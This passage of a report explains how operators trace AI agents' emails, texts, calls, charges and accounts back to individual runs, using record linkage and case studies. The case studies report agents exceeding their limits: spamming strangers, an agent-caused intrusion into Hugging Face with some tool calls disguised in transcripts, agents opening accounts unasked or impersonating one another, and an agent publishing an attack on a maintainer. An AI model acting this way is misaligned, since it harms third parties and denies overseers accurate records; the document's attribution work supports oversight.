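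The day numbers also need checking. Christmas Day is "Day 268" in the log, but Willison's link opens the replay for day 265. AI Digest dates Day 266 to 23 December, so day 265 was 22 December, the first day of the kindness goal.

This is a strong match because the subject is long and unusual and the times agree to the minute. The log entries are the agent's own reports, which can be unreliable, but Pike's copy independently confirms that the email arrived. Willison could match the email to the logs without a Message-ID because the agent had its own address and the project had published its logs. If the logs had been private, he would have had to ask Sage.

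The address identifies the agent but not the session in which it sent the email. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that AI Village's agents carry a memory file from one session to the next. The reports show that Claude Opus 4.5 used four sessions to write and send this email. It chose Pike as the recipient in the first and sent the email in the last. If Sage treated each session as a run, an investigator would need both of those runs to explain what happened.

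The model's name in the address also caused confusion. Willison saw comments from people who were outraged that Anthropic, which makes Claude, would send such an email, although Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment. They had mistaken the model provider for the operator. The domain agentvillage.org and the project's name at the end of the email were better clues to the operator's identity.

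Other recipients complained to the project directly. AI Digest reports that Claude Opus found a message from the developer Dan Abramov asking it to tell the other agents that spamming people isn't kind. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Because each agent has its own mailbox, even a one-word reply can show which agent sent the original email.

Identifying the exact email van Rossum replied to is harder. The agent's log records an email to him at 10:28 AM Pacific time (18:28 UTC), but AI Digest's timeline lists the complaints at 18:10 that day, apparently also in UTC. He may have been answering an earlier email, or the timeline may be wrong, since an AI model wrote it and it carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The `In-Reply-To` field in his reply would probably show which email he was answering.

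The project later told its agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison points out that an agent with a browser could still open a free webmail account elsewhere, and that address wouldn't be in the operator's register.

### Text messages

An agent usually sends texts through a messaging company's API. The company's log typically contains the sender's and recipient's phone numbers, the time, the delivery status and a message ID. If the agent's operator logs the same ID, the operator can match the text to a step in the agent's run. The recipient normally sees only the sender's number or name, the text and the time.

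Suppose all 40 runs share one phone number. Runs 12 and 31 both text the same customer on Monday, and the customer replies "No thanks" on Tuesday. An ordinary text has no equivalent of the `In-Reply-To` field, so the reply doesn't show which message it answers. The customer's number rules out the other 38 runs, but the firm has to use timing and wording to choose between runs 12 and 31. If only run 12 had texted that customer, the customer's number would have been enough to identify the run.

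When a customer replies "STOP" to a text from run 12, the messaging company commonly blocks further texts from that number to the customer, so run 31 may be unable to text the customer from the same number.

Giving each run its own phone number would solve this, but numbers usually have a monthly fee, and the firm may have to register them before sending texts. The firm could instead assign each number to one run at a time, as with reused cards, and trace a late reply by the date of the original text. Including a short reference in each text, such as "Ref 7K2", would cost less, and the reference would also appear in a screenshot.

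Sender registration lets a carrier identify the business that sent a text, but not the run. In the US, mobile carriers require businesses that send automated texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register the company and the purpose of the messages, such as delivery updates. One registration can cover many numbers, so all 40 shopkeeping runs could share one. The firm then couldn't tell from the registration which run sent a message.

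Some countries also let businesses send texts under a name instead of a number. Recipients generally can't reply to these texts, so the firm can't use replies to trace them.

### Phone calls and signed caller ID

US and Canadian carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to sign caller ID information. The signature covers the calling number, the number called, the time and a level of confidence in the caller's right to use the number:

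- **A:** The carrier knows the customer and has established that they may use the number.
- **B:** The carrier knows the customer but hasn't established their right to the number.
- **C:** The carrier knows only where the call entered its network.

The signed data also includes an origin identifier, which the carrier can use to trace the call to a customer or an entry point. No standard field identifies an AI agent's run. If all 40 runs call through the same account and number, their calls will probably all get level A and may have the same origin identifier.

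The number called and the time are more useful to the firm. If a carrier's record shows a call to a supplier at 14:05, the firm can search for a run that called that supplier then. If two runs called it within seconds of each other, the firm needs the call identifier from its phone provider.

The person who answers doesn't see the signed data, and their phone may show a "verified" label or only the number. The signature can disappear when a call passes through older equipment, and investigators then have to trace the call from carrier to carrier.

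Even when the firm has found the right call, the phone company's ordinary record contains only the numbers, start time and duration, not the conversation. If a supplier complains that the agent agreed to buy 500 shirts, the firm needs a recording or transcript to check. An automatic transcript can contain errors, such as "fifteen" for "fifty", so a recording is better evidence if the firm was allowed to make one and kept it.

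## How can records be matched when they share no identifier?

When no card, key or address leads to a single run, the operator can compare details that appear in both sets of records, such as the time, the amount and the shop. Each detail may fit many runs, but together they can make one run far more likely than the rest. Statisticians call this probabilistic record linkage. They developed it largely for records about people, for example to match a patient across two files that share no patient number.

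### How record linkage works

The standard version of the method comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969). An investigator compares two records field by field and concludes that they match, that they don't match, or that the evidence is too weak to decide at the chosen error levels.

For the firm with 40 shopkeeping agents, one record is the $11.28 charge and the other is the log of a run. The firm's software finds the purchase in that log that is closest in time to the charge, then compares the time, the merchant and the amount. Each field needs two probabilities:

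- **m** is the chance that the field agrees if this run really caused the charge. It is usually a little below 1, because clocks differ and shops change the final amount.
- **u** is the chance that the field agrees if this run did not cause the charge.

If a field agrees, the odds of a match are multiplied by m/u. If it disagrees, they are multiplied by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally less than 1. The full calculation when all three fields agree is:

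odds of a match = prior odds × (m/u for time) × (m/u for merchant) × (m/u for amount)

The prior odds are the odds that two records match before anyone compares their fields. According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 rule didn't use prior odds because they stated it in terms of error rates. Bayes' theorem combines Fellegi and Sunter's ratios with the prior odds to give the odds of a match after the comparison. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a 2020 review of the field, finds the method easier to interpret this way.

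A shared rare value is better evidence of a match than a shared common one. Howard Newcombe gave rare values more weight in 1959, and Fellegi and Sunter later formalised his work. An amount of $11.28 would normally be more useful than $10.00, because fewer unrelated purchases cost exactly $11.28.

### The $11.28 charge with three matching fields

Suppose all 40 runs share the company card and the firm wants to know whether run 12 made the charge. Assume for now that exactly one of the 40 did, and that the firm has no reason to suspect any run more than another. The prior odds that run 12 made the charge are then 1 to 39.

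Run 12's log has a purchase within a minute of the charge, from the same merchant and for the same amount. To find u for the time, suppose each run makes three purchases an hour on average, at random moments. The window is two minutes long, so an unrelated run has this chance of making at least one purchase in it:

1 − e^(−3 × 2/60) = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

The other probabilities in the table are also invented. The last column gives the odds after each new piece of evidence.

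| Evidence | m | u | m/u | Odds that run 12 made the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 39 |
| Purchase within a minute either side | 0.95 | 0.095 | 10 | About 1 to 4 |
| Same merchant | 0.98 | 0.05 | 19.6 | About 5 to 1 |
| Same amount | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | About 450 to 1 |

Odds of 450 to 1 are a probability of 99.8%, which looks conclusive.

### Why 450 to 1 is wrong

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent. MoJ Analytical Services, a team at the UK's Ministry of Justice, calls this a key assumption of the model. Smith and Elliot state it more exactly in *Improving record linkage via Occam’s razor*: the comparisons must be independent of each other once we know whether the records match.

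The merchant and the amount clearly aren't independent here. The merchant is a registrar, and $11.28 is its price for a popular kind of domain. The firm took its 1% figure from purchases at other shops, where that exact price is rare. Among purchases from this registrar, suppose half cost $11.28. Once the merchant agrees, an unrelated run has a 50% chance of agreeing on the amount too, so the ratio for the amount is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, instead of 90:

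(1/39) × 10 × 19.6 × 1.8 ≈ 9

The odds are now about 9 to 1 in favor of run 12, so the chance that it is the wrong answer has risen from about 0.2% to about 10%, although the logs have not changed.

The firm could have noticed the mistake by checking its figures against each other. If 5% of unrelated purchases come from the registrar and half of those cost $11.28, then at least 2.5% of unrelated purchases cost $11.28, so the overall figure cannot be 1%.

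A simple remedy is to treat merchant and amount as one field and count how often both agree. The firm should do the same for other details that go together, such as a product and its price or a city and its postcode.

### The possibility that none of the 40 runs did it

An employee could also have used the company card, or the charge could have come from a run whose log is missing. Software that only ranks the 40 runs will always put one of them first, even when none made the charge.

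Suppose the firm puts the chance that none of the runs did it at 20%. Dividing the remaining 80% equally gives each run a 2% chance. The prior odds for run 12 fall to 1:49, and the final odds fall from about 9:1 to about 7:1.

So far the firm has looked only at run 12's log. If it also searches the other 39 and finds no purchase resembling the charge, it can practically rule those runs out. The main alternative is then that none of the 40 did it and run 12's similar purchase is a coincidence. The three ratios for run 12 multiply to about 353, so the firm can compare the two explanations directly:

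run 12 : none of them = (2% × 353) : 20% ≈ 35 to 1

Searching the other logs has therefore strengthened the match considerably. If the firm had started with a 50% chance that no run was responsible, the same search would have left the odds at about 9 to 1. This starting figure is best based on evidence, such as the share of the card's past charges that employees made.

Suppose run 27 made an identical purchase in the same minute. Runs 12 and 27 would each have a probability of about 49%. Probabilistic linkage can't break this tie, because the same fields agree for both runs. The Statistical Society of Canada explains that it can break some ties that arise when investigators only count matching fields, because a match on stronger fields outweighs a match on weaker ones.

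If the statement contains two identical charges, software that evaluates each pair separately might assign both to run 12. It needs a rule against matching one purchase to two charges, unless the shop is known to split its payments.

### Clock errors

A wrong clock can turn good evidence for a match into evidence against it. If run 12's clock is three minutes slow, its purchase falls outside the two-minute window. The ratio for time then falls from 10 to 0.05/0.905, or about 0.055, and the odds for run 12, the correct match, drop from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 20. Another run that happened to buy something within the window could then rank above it.

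A constant error is fairly easy to correct. The firm can measure the gap between the two clocks using several charges it has already traced by order number. Time-zone mistakes, like the possible one with the AI Village email, are also constant, though much larger. Irregular delays are harder to correct because no single adjustment fits them all.

The firm could use a wider window, but agreement would then be weaker evidence. With five minutes either side, an unrelated run has a 39% chance of making a purchase in the window, so even if the true purchase almost always falls inside, the ratio is only about 2.5. The wider window is still useful for ruling runs out, since a run with no purchase in those ten minutes is very unlikely to be the right one.

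Some records have a date but no time. At three purchases an hour, nearly every run would have bought something that day, so the date would hardly help to tell the runs apart.

### Batched charges

A merchant may combine several orders into one charge. Three domains at $11.28 each would appear as $33.84, and a search for one purchase of $33.84 would find nothing. If the company's runs had placed 20 such orders that day, any three would add up to the right total, giving 1,140 possible combinations.

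The amount can still show how many orders the charge covers, but the firm needs the merchant's invoice to find out which ones. The charge may also come from three runs instead of one, and software that links each charge to only one run would miss at least two of them.

### Identical runs working in parallel

The calculation for run 12 assumed that the runs buy things at random times. That assumption fails if a scheduler starts all 40 runs at 09:00 with the same task, because they may all reach the registrar's checkout at about 09:12 and order the same kind of domain. Every field would then agree about as often for the wrong runs as for the right one, so the ratios would all be close to 1 and each run would keep roughly the 1 in 40 chance it started with.

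*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents in general, saying there is no deterministic way to pick out one agent among thousands with the same structure. It proposes identifying agents partly by a "behavioural fingerprint", based on measurements of how an agent performs over time. The fingerprint is meant to reveal when somebody has secretly replaced an agent's model. It would probably be much less useful for telling apart 40 copies of the same model that are all working properly.

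Differences between tasks help more than differences in behaviour. Each of the firm's runs manages a different shop, so a shop name, a delivery address or an unusual product in the merchant's record could leave only one candidate run. The operator can also start the runs a few minutes apart, but this helps only if the gaps are larger than the clock errors and the runs take about the same time to reach the checkout.

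### When a match is good enough

Odds of 9 to 1 justify reading run 12's log, but not shutting the run down without reading it. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains how Fellegi and Sunter's rule handles such cases with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews the pairs in between. For given limits on false links and false non-links, the rule sends as few pairs as possible to the reviewer.

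The thresholds depend on which fields are available. If the logging software left out the amounts, the firm can't reuse thresholds it calculated for records with all three fields.

The firm can also set a threshold by comparing costs. Suppose it would lose $500 by acting on a false match, and an employee could settle the question for $20 by asking the registrar for the order number. At odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the match, acting without checking has an expected cost of about $50, so the check is worthwhile. If the firm wrongly treated merchant and amount as independent, it would calculate odds of 450 to 1 and an expected cost of about $1.10, and would skip a check it needed.

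Probabilities also show how many errors to expect across many matches. If the firm accepts 200 matches with a probability of 95% each, about ten will be false. This estimate is only as good as the figures for m and u. Fellegi and Sunter gave ways of estimating these from the records being linked, but an operator of agents can do something more direct:

1. Give each run its own card for a month, so that the correct answer for every charge is known.
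2. Hide the card numbers from the matching software.
3. Count how often each field agrees for the right run and for the wrong ones.
4. Use these figures to match a second month's charges, again with the card numbers hidden, and count the false and missed matches.

The test should include some charges made by employees so that the firm can learn how often the software wrongly attributes such charges to a run.

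### Partial identifiers

Many records contain a partial identifier, a value that appears in both records being matched but could belong to more than one run. It is better for matching than a time or an amount.

The last four digits of a card aren't unique, but they can be much stronger evidence than the time and merchant combined. If each run has its own card with a random ending, an unrelated run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the right one. If the starting odds are 1 to 39, a matching ending alone raises them to about 256 to 1.

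Other values help identify the operator but not the run. If all 40 runs connect from the same network address, the address has a likelihood ratio of 1 when the firm compares one run with another, so it doesn't change their relative odds. But few strangers could use that address, so a match makes an outside culprit much less likely. Investigators therefore need to say whether a match helps identify the operator, the run or both.

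### How the ROME team matched firewall alerts to episodes

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a real case of matching records mainly by time. A team at Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME, which practised tasks in separate episodes, each corresponding to a run. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers.

The alerts showed which servers were involved but not which episode. At first the team didn't suspect the agent and treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals.

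The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found the tool calls that had led to the traffic in the model logs for those episodes.

The timing of a single alert would have been weak evidence of which episode caused it. The system that runs ROME's tasks can support tens of thousands of environments at once, so many episodes could be active at any moment. An episode that matches several alerts is stronger evidence. If an unrelated episode had a 30% chance of running code at the time of any one alert, it would match all of five independent alerts only about 0.2% of the time. Alerts a few seconds apart aren't independent, so they shouldn't be counted as separate matches.

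The tool calls were stronger evidence because their contents explained the traffic. The team used the times to decide which logs to read, then used those logs to confirm the cause. The team doesn't report how many alerts it matched, how closely the times agreed or whether any alerts remained unexplained, so its rates of false and missed matches are unknown.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found they had the same incident

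The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which Chocron and colleagues use as an example of split evidence, required a different kind of match. OpenAI's agents had caused it during an internal test of their hacking ability, and the two companies connected their investigations over five days in July:

| Date | What happened | Known link between the investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. | None |
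| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. | None |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which staff linked to the test. | None |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its own investigation and contacted Hugging Face again. | Credentials, a hostname and an account at a third company |
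| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributed the intrusion to its models. | Established |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but said the company didn't know which model the system used, or even whether the model was hosted or one the attacker had downloaded.

OpenAI explains in its later technical report how the match was made. On 20 July, its staff were examining files from an account that its agents had used for storage at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face also said its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents.

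All three clues were partial identifiers of unequal strength. OpenAI says the matching credentials made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. Some of the Hugging Face credentials its agents had collected were already exposed on the internet, so another attacker could have found them too. The login for the Organization 1 account had also been public. The hostname was more specific because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research.

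The clues weren't fully independent either. OpenAI had found the credentials in the Organization 1 account, so a second attacker with access to that account could have produced both matches. The hostname pointed to OpenAI separately, so it was more useful than another credential from the same files would have been.

Matching by time, as the ROME team did, would probably have failed because the intrusion ended on 13 July, six days before the alert. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert wasn't part of the chain of events that led to the intrusion. The companies had been in contact since 17 July but found the connection only when they compared specific values from their investigations.

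### From the company to the run

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as sources, and identified the test in which they were running. This established that OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, and narrowed the search to a group of runs. The statement didn't identify the run behind any particular action.

The hostname couldn't identify the run because many runs used the same server. Until early July, many of them also shared one login for it, so a record of that login wouldn't have told them apart either.

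Hugging Face connected the attacking agents' commands with their effects on its platform by comparing agent logs left on an outside system with its own platform logs. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions recovered from the agent logs, between 9 and 13 July. Someone with OpenAI's records would still have had to find the run that issued each command.

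Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to those records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so no single run is responsible for the whole incident, though one is still responsible for each individual action.

To test how complete their collection of about 1,300 transcripts was, they took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had left for one another on OpenAI's package server. An AI model then searched the transcripts for the origin of each message:

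| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact tool call | 93 |
| Probably found the agent, but not the tool call | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

With a sample of this size, the true share traceable to a tool call could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. Some transcripts ended too early, and others lost activity when an agent's computing environment was reset. Because of these gaps, some records can't be matched to the step that caused them, even when the agent is known.

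Tracing messages was easier than tracing the $11.28 charge, because a message's text could appear in both the transcript and the server's record. Names were less reliable. Some agents impersonated others, and some had exactly the same task, so a task name in a message didn't necessarily identify its sender.

The transcripts could be wrong too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some tool calls in about 7% of transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different logs or different attempts. An investigator who relies on a tool call to confirm a match should check it against a log that the agent couldn't alter.

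The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example after checking the date on its computer, and spaced the actions in between evenly. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were under about a minute, and the worst was about nine hours.

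Most of these estimates would be accurate enough for the one-minute window in the $11.28 example, but about one true match in ten would fall outside it. The real share of missed matches could be higher, because the test favoured parts of the transcripts where known times were close together. Known times were scarce near the beginning and end of a run, so a charge there would need a much wider window or other evidence.

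## What fails when the agent opens accounts under new identities?

A credential register lists only the cards, keys and addresses that the operator issued. If an agent opens an account itself, the register has no entry for it, and receipts, renewal notices and complaints go to whatever address the agent gave at sign-up. Comparing times and amounts, as with the $11.28 charge, doesn't help either, because the operator first needs a record to compare.

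Suppose run 12 opens an account with a web host, using a webmail address unknown to the firm. If it pays with its own virtual card, the firm will see the charge and can ask the host about it. If it chooses a free plan, the firm receives no notice of the account.

Some agents have apparently opened accounts without being asked. *Agents Unleashed* describes a user of OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own computer, whose agent rang him one morning after, he said, registering a phone number and connecting it to a voice service on its own. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says nearly half of the agent activity it detected in its customers' sessions took place during account opening, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*. That figure excludes any agents BioCatch missed, and agents may be easier to detect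 when filling in a long application form than when checking a balance.

### Three kinds of unregistered account

The evidence depends on whether the agent creates an account openly as part of its task, creates one in the user's name without being asked, or uses an invented or borrowed identity.

| Evidence | Opened openly for the task | In the user's name, unasked | Invented or borrowed identity |
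|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up steps in the trajectory | Present, and the instructions explain them | Present, but nothing in the instructions mentions an account | Present if the log is complete, with the false details the agent entered |
| Confirmation message | In the run's mailbox | In the user's mailbox | In a mailbox the operator may not know about |
| Funding | The run's card | The user's saved card, or none | Any source the agent could reach, or none |
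| Identity held by the provider | The firm's | A real user's | Nobody's, or an uninvolved person's |

An agent may create an account openly, as part of its task. For example, if the firm tells run 12 to sell a shop's goods on a new marketplace, run 12 has to open an account there. Only a register entry is missing, and the firm's software can add one when the run submits a sign-up form or receives a welcome message. As with a subscription, the entry should also name the person responsible for the account.

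When an agent opens an account in the user's name, the provider's record contains a real employee's name and address. The employee may not know about the account and may have deleted the confirmation message as spam. An investigator who has only this record will probably attribute the account to the employee. The provider's sign-in log can correct this error if it shows that every session came from the machine that hosted run 12.

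When an agent opens an account under an invented or borrowed identity, the name on the account leads nowhere or to someone uninvolved. But the agent had to enter that name, so once the provider or a complainant tells the firm what it is, the firm can find the run by searching complete trajectories for it. Until then, details the agent didn't choose are more useful, such as the sign-up time, the network address and the source of any money. If the agent paid with one of the firm's cards, the payment will appear on the firm's statement.

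The provider often can't tell which of the three cases it is dealing with. An account in an employee's name looks the same whether or not the employee asked for it, and only the run's instructions show the difference.

### Comparing records with steps, and steps with records

Reconciliation means comparing two lists and explaining every entry that appears on only one of them. An operator can start with other companies' records and look for the step behind each, or start with the steps and look for the record that each should have produced. Suppose the firm does both for one month:

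| Starting point | Entries | Matched | Left over | Explanation of the leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party records | 500 | 488 | 12 | 7 purchases by employees, 3 renewals of old orders, 2 unexplained |
| Steps that should have left a record | 510 | 488 | 22 | 15 orders blocked or abandoned, 4 charges not yet received, 3 sign-ups with companies missing from the register |

An unexplained bill usually gets noticed, but the three sign-ups don't produce one, so the firm has to start from the agent's steps to find them. Useful signs in a trajectory include a form sent to an unfamiliar site, a welcome message, and a tool result containing a new key or account number. The firm can also check its network log for connections to companies it doesn't deal with, which may reveal an account even if the trajectory is incomplete.

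Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a system that creates a certificate for each important action an agent takes. Two of its ideas would help here. One is a measure of how much of the expected evidence has arrived:

receipt completeness = expected receipts that arrived ÷ all expected receipts

The software around the agent produces Wang's receipts at up to four stages: before input, before a tool call, after the tool call and before output. If all four receipts are expected and only the one after the tool call arrives, completeness is 0.25. Completeness was 0.516 on Wang's benchmark because it deliberately included systems that can only import evidence after an action.

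If the firm applied the same measure to outside records, it would have 488 of 510, or 95.7%. Leaving out the 15 orders that never went through and the four late charges raises this to 488 of 491, or 99.4%, but the remaining three are all unregistered accounts.

Wang's other useful idea is a "non-execution proof", a record that an action never took place because the software blocked it, somebody paused it or the agent abandoned it. With such records, the firm could immediately explain the 15 missing orders and focus on the three sign-ups.

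Both comparisons will miss an account if the sign-up is missing from the trajectory and the provider writes to an unknown address. That could happen if a log ended early, as some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion did.

### Why clean accounts are no evidence about hidden ones

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its runs has a hidden account. It checks all 400 accounts in its register and explains every record. It would expect this result whether or not a hidden account exists, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the chance is still 10%.

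A larger check of the same kind wouldn't help, because an account that isn't in the register still couldn't be picked. Inspecting 400 accounts can support a conclusion about other accounts only if those accounts could have been picked too.

To learn something about hidden accounts, the firm needs a search that could have found one. It can test its search by having employees open ten accounts from inside practice runs without registering them. If the search finds eight of the ten, it would miss a real hidden account about 20% of the time. Suppose it then finds nothing in the real runs:

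odds of a hidden account = (1/9) × 0.2 = 1/45

The chance has fallen from 10% to about 2%. The lower figure holds only if the practice accounts resemble the real ones. A search that looks for welcome messages in the firm's mailboxes could find all ten practice accounts and still miss a real account whose messages go elsewhere.

Missing activity in a known account can occasionally suggest that the agent has a hidden one. If run 12 reports that it wrote to ten suppliers but its mailbox contains no sent mail, the report may be false, or run 12 may have used another mailbox. Asking one of the suppliers would show which.

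### Recording whose account the agent used

The operator could avoid much of this searching by recording, at the time of each action, whose account the agent is using. Wang's certificates include this as "account provenance", which can be company, personal or unknown. It is one of ten facts about the boundary an action crosses. Others include who owns the destination, whether the public can see it and whether the action is reversible.

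The certificate goes through five checkpoints. Before the action, software decides whether to allow it, block it, simulate it first or ask a person. It then opens the certificate, records what the agent was assuming, waits for approval if necessary and records the outcome. If run 12 tried to upload a website through an account that wasn't in the register, the software could mark the account as unknown and hold the upload until an employee checked it.

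When Wang removed all ten boundary facts, the share of benchmark cases that the software decided correctly fell from 100% to 87.5%, and the share it sent to a person fell from 29.2% to 16.7%. This suggests that the facts matter, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of account provenance. The evidence is also thin, because the 96 cases are 24 scenarios repeated on four kinds of system, Wang tested a reference implementation of the design, and the scenarios and exact decision rules aren't public.

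There are practical objections too:

- **The value may be wrong.** As with a run number, the operator's software should fill this in rather than the agent. Even then, an account that the agent opened in an employee's name without being asked could end up marked as personal.
- **The software may not recognise the action.** Wang points out that the same publication can appear as a shell command on one system and a tool call on another. If run 12 writes a script that signs up for a service, the software may see only a command to run a script.
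- **The check may come too late.** Some systems report an action only after it has happened. Wang labels these "observe-only" so that nobody mistakes a later record for an approval.
- **The provider doesn't have the certificate.** A stranger with a complaint about the website can't use it unless the operator cooperates.

Account provenance still seems worth recording for an operator that controls its agents' software. It requires one extra field, and an unknown account is far easier to investigate on the day an agent first uses it than a year later.

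### Binding an agent to a legal identity

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, a remedy that would also help outsiders. It means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which can be looked up in a registry to find the owner. The agent's account could be under any name, as long as somebody could find the person or company behind it.

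A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only for a good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request it and under what conditions.

They also raise several objections. Any such system has to collect personal information, which can leak. Less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Somebody could steal an agent's identifier or strip out identity information attached to content as metadata. For these reasons, they don't think binding suits every use of agents.

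Existing log-ins provide only part of the information needed for tracing. Some services identify users only by pseudonyms. An OAuth token works with one service, so it can't show that the same agent has accounts at a registrar and a web host, or which agent created a helper.

The hardest problem for an investigator is that binding works only if providers require it. A provider that serves both people and agents can't easily demand an identifier from agents alone, because an agent without one can use the ordinary sign-up page. Requiring identification from everyone would prevent this, but people would lose their anonymity too. Since a binding names a person or company, the firm's 40 runs could also all share the same binding.

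### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project wants a human involved in new contributions. The account was used by an agent that went by MJ Rathbun, which responded with a blog post attacking him.

Outsiders could see quite a lot about the account, but none of it led to the operator. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, pointed to the numbered request and to a row of crustacean emoji on the account's profile, which suggested OpenClaw. A reader of Shambaugh's blog searched for the profile picture and found Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

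In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two explanations for the post. Somebody might have told the agent to write it, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent might have decided to write it, perhaps after changing its own "soul" document, which describes an OpenClaw agent's personality. Either would have resulted in the same post on the same blog. Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity, and a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to collect the data.

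Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the post eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time.

The pattern is strong evidence of automation, since one person could hardly have kept it up by hand. It is much weaker evidence about the post itself, because a person could have typed a single instruction in the eighth hour and the other 58 hours would have looked the same. Shambaugh accepted that the data didn't show whether the operator had directed the post.

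He also tried plotting the agent's activity by time of day, which can suggest a person's time zone. But much of that activity was replies to other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake.

The agent's own statements weren't useful evidence. In one comment it mentioned guidance to stop arguing with maintainers, which suggested that a person was supervising it, but it also said that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on.

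He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove the claim by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts. The test is sensible because it excludes people who merely say the agent is theirs. It shows that the claimant controls the account on the day of the test, but not who they are or who wrote an earlier post.

The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but said, "I'm not going to tell you who I am," according to Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

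The operator had also told the agent to schedule regular checks of GitHub, which fits the even spacing in Shambaugh's data. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes part of the statement, in which the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. Most of the operator's messages were short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent stayed online for six days after the post, and the operator didn't explain why.

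| Question | Before the operator came forward | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | The one using crabby-rathbun | The same |
| Which software? | Probably OpenClaw | OpenClaw |
| Whose model? | Unknown | Several providers' models, in rotation |
| Which operator? | Unknown | An anonymous person |
| Did a person order the post? | Unknown | The operator says no |

Shambaugh believes the operator's account of the post. The account is plausible, but the operator has the most to lose if it is false. A complete trajectory would be better evidence, because it would contain the messages the agent received before writing the post.

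The operator published the agent's soul document, which included the instruction "Don't stand down" and another to push back when necessary. It also contained an invitation for the agent to edit the file, so the published text alone doesn't show who wrote a given line or whether the line was there on the day of the post. Shambaugh had asked for the document's history for this reason. An operator whose agents can rewrite their own instructions should save a copy at the start of each run and log every change.

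If the agent had used several providers, an investigator would also have to find the one whose model wrote the post. The post was about 1,100 words long, so a provider that had kept its model's output could have searched for it. The other providers would have found only pieces of the agent's earlier or later work.

The operator had the machine and could have traced the same accounts to the session in minutes. Everyone else depended on the operator's decision to write to Shambaugh.

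### Agents that log in as bank customers

Banks have a related problem even when they know who owns an account. If a customer gives an agent a username and password, the bank records the agent's logins as the customer's.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that large US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. Most of the agents had the customer's permission but not the bank's. One executive said it was hard to tell agents apart, or to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had gained access on its own. Some agents had also contacted call centres.

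Mills's unnamed sources told Axios that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. A bank can't easily confirm this from its own records, because the user and the agent's provider hold the instructions. The sources also said many banks couldn't tell whether a user had directed an agent's activity. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Reuters separately reported that banks were blocking agents, but that only Axios reported the claim about instructions.

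Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, and National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514* give further details of the banks' positions:

| Company | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents that it detects using customers' credentials, but supports data sharing through open banking providers |
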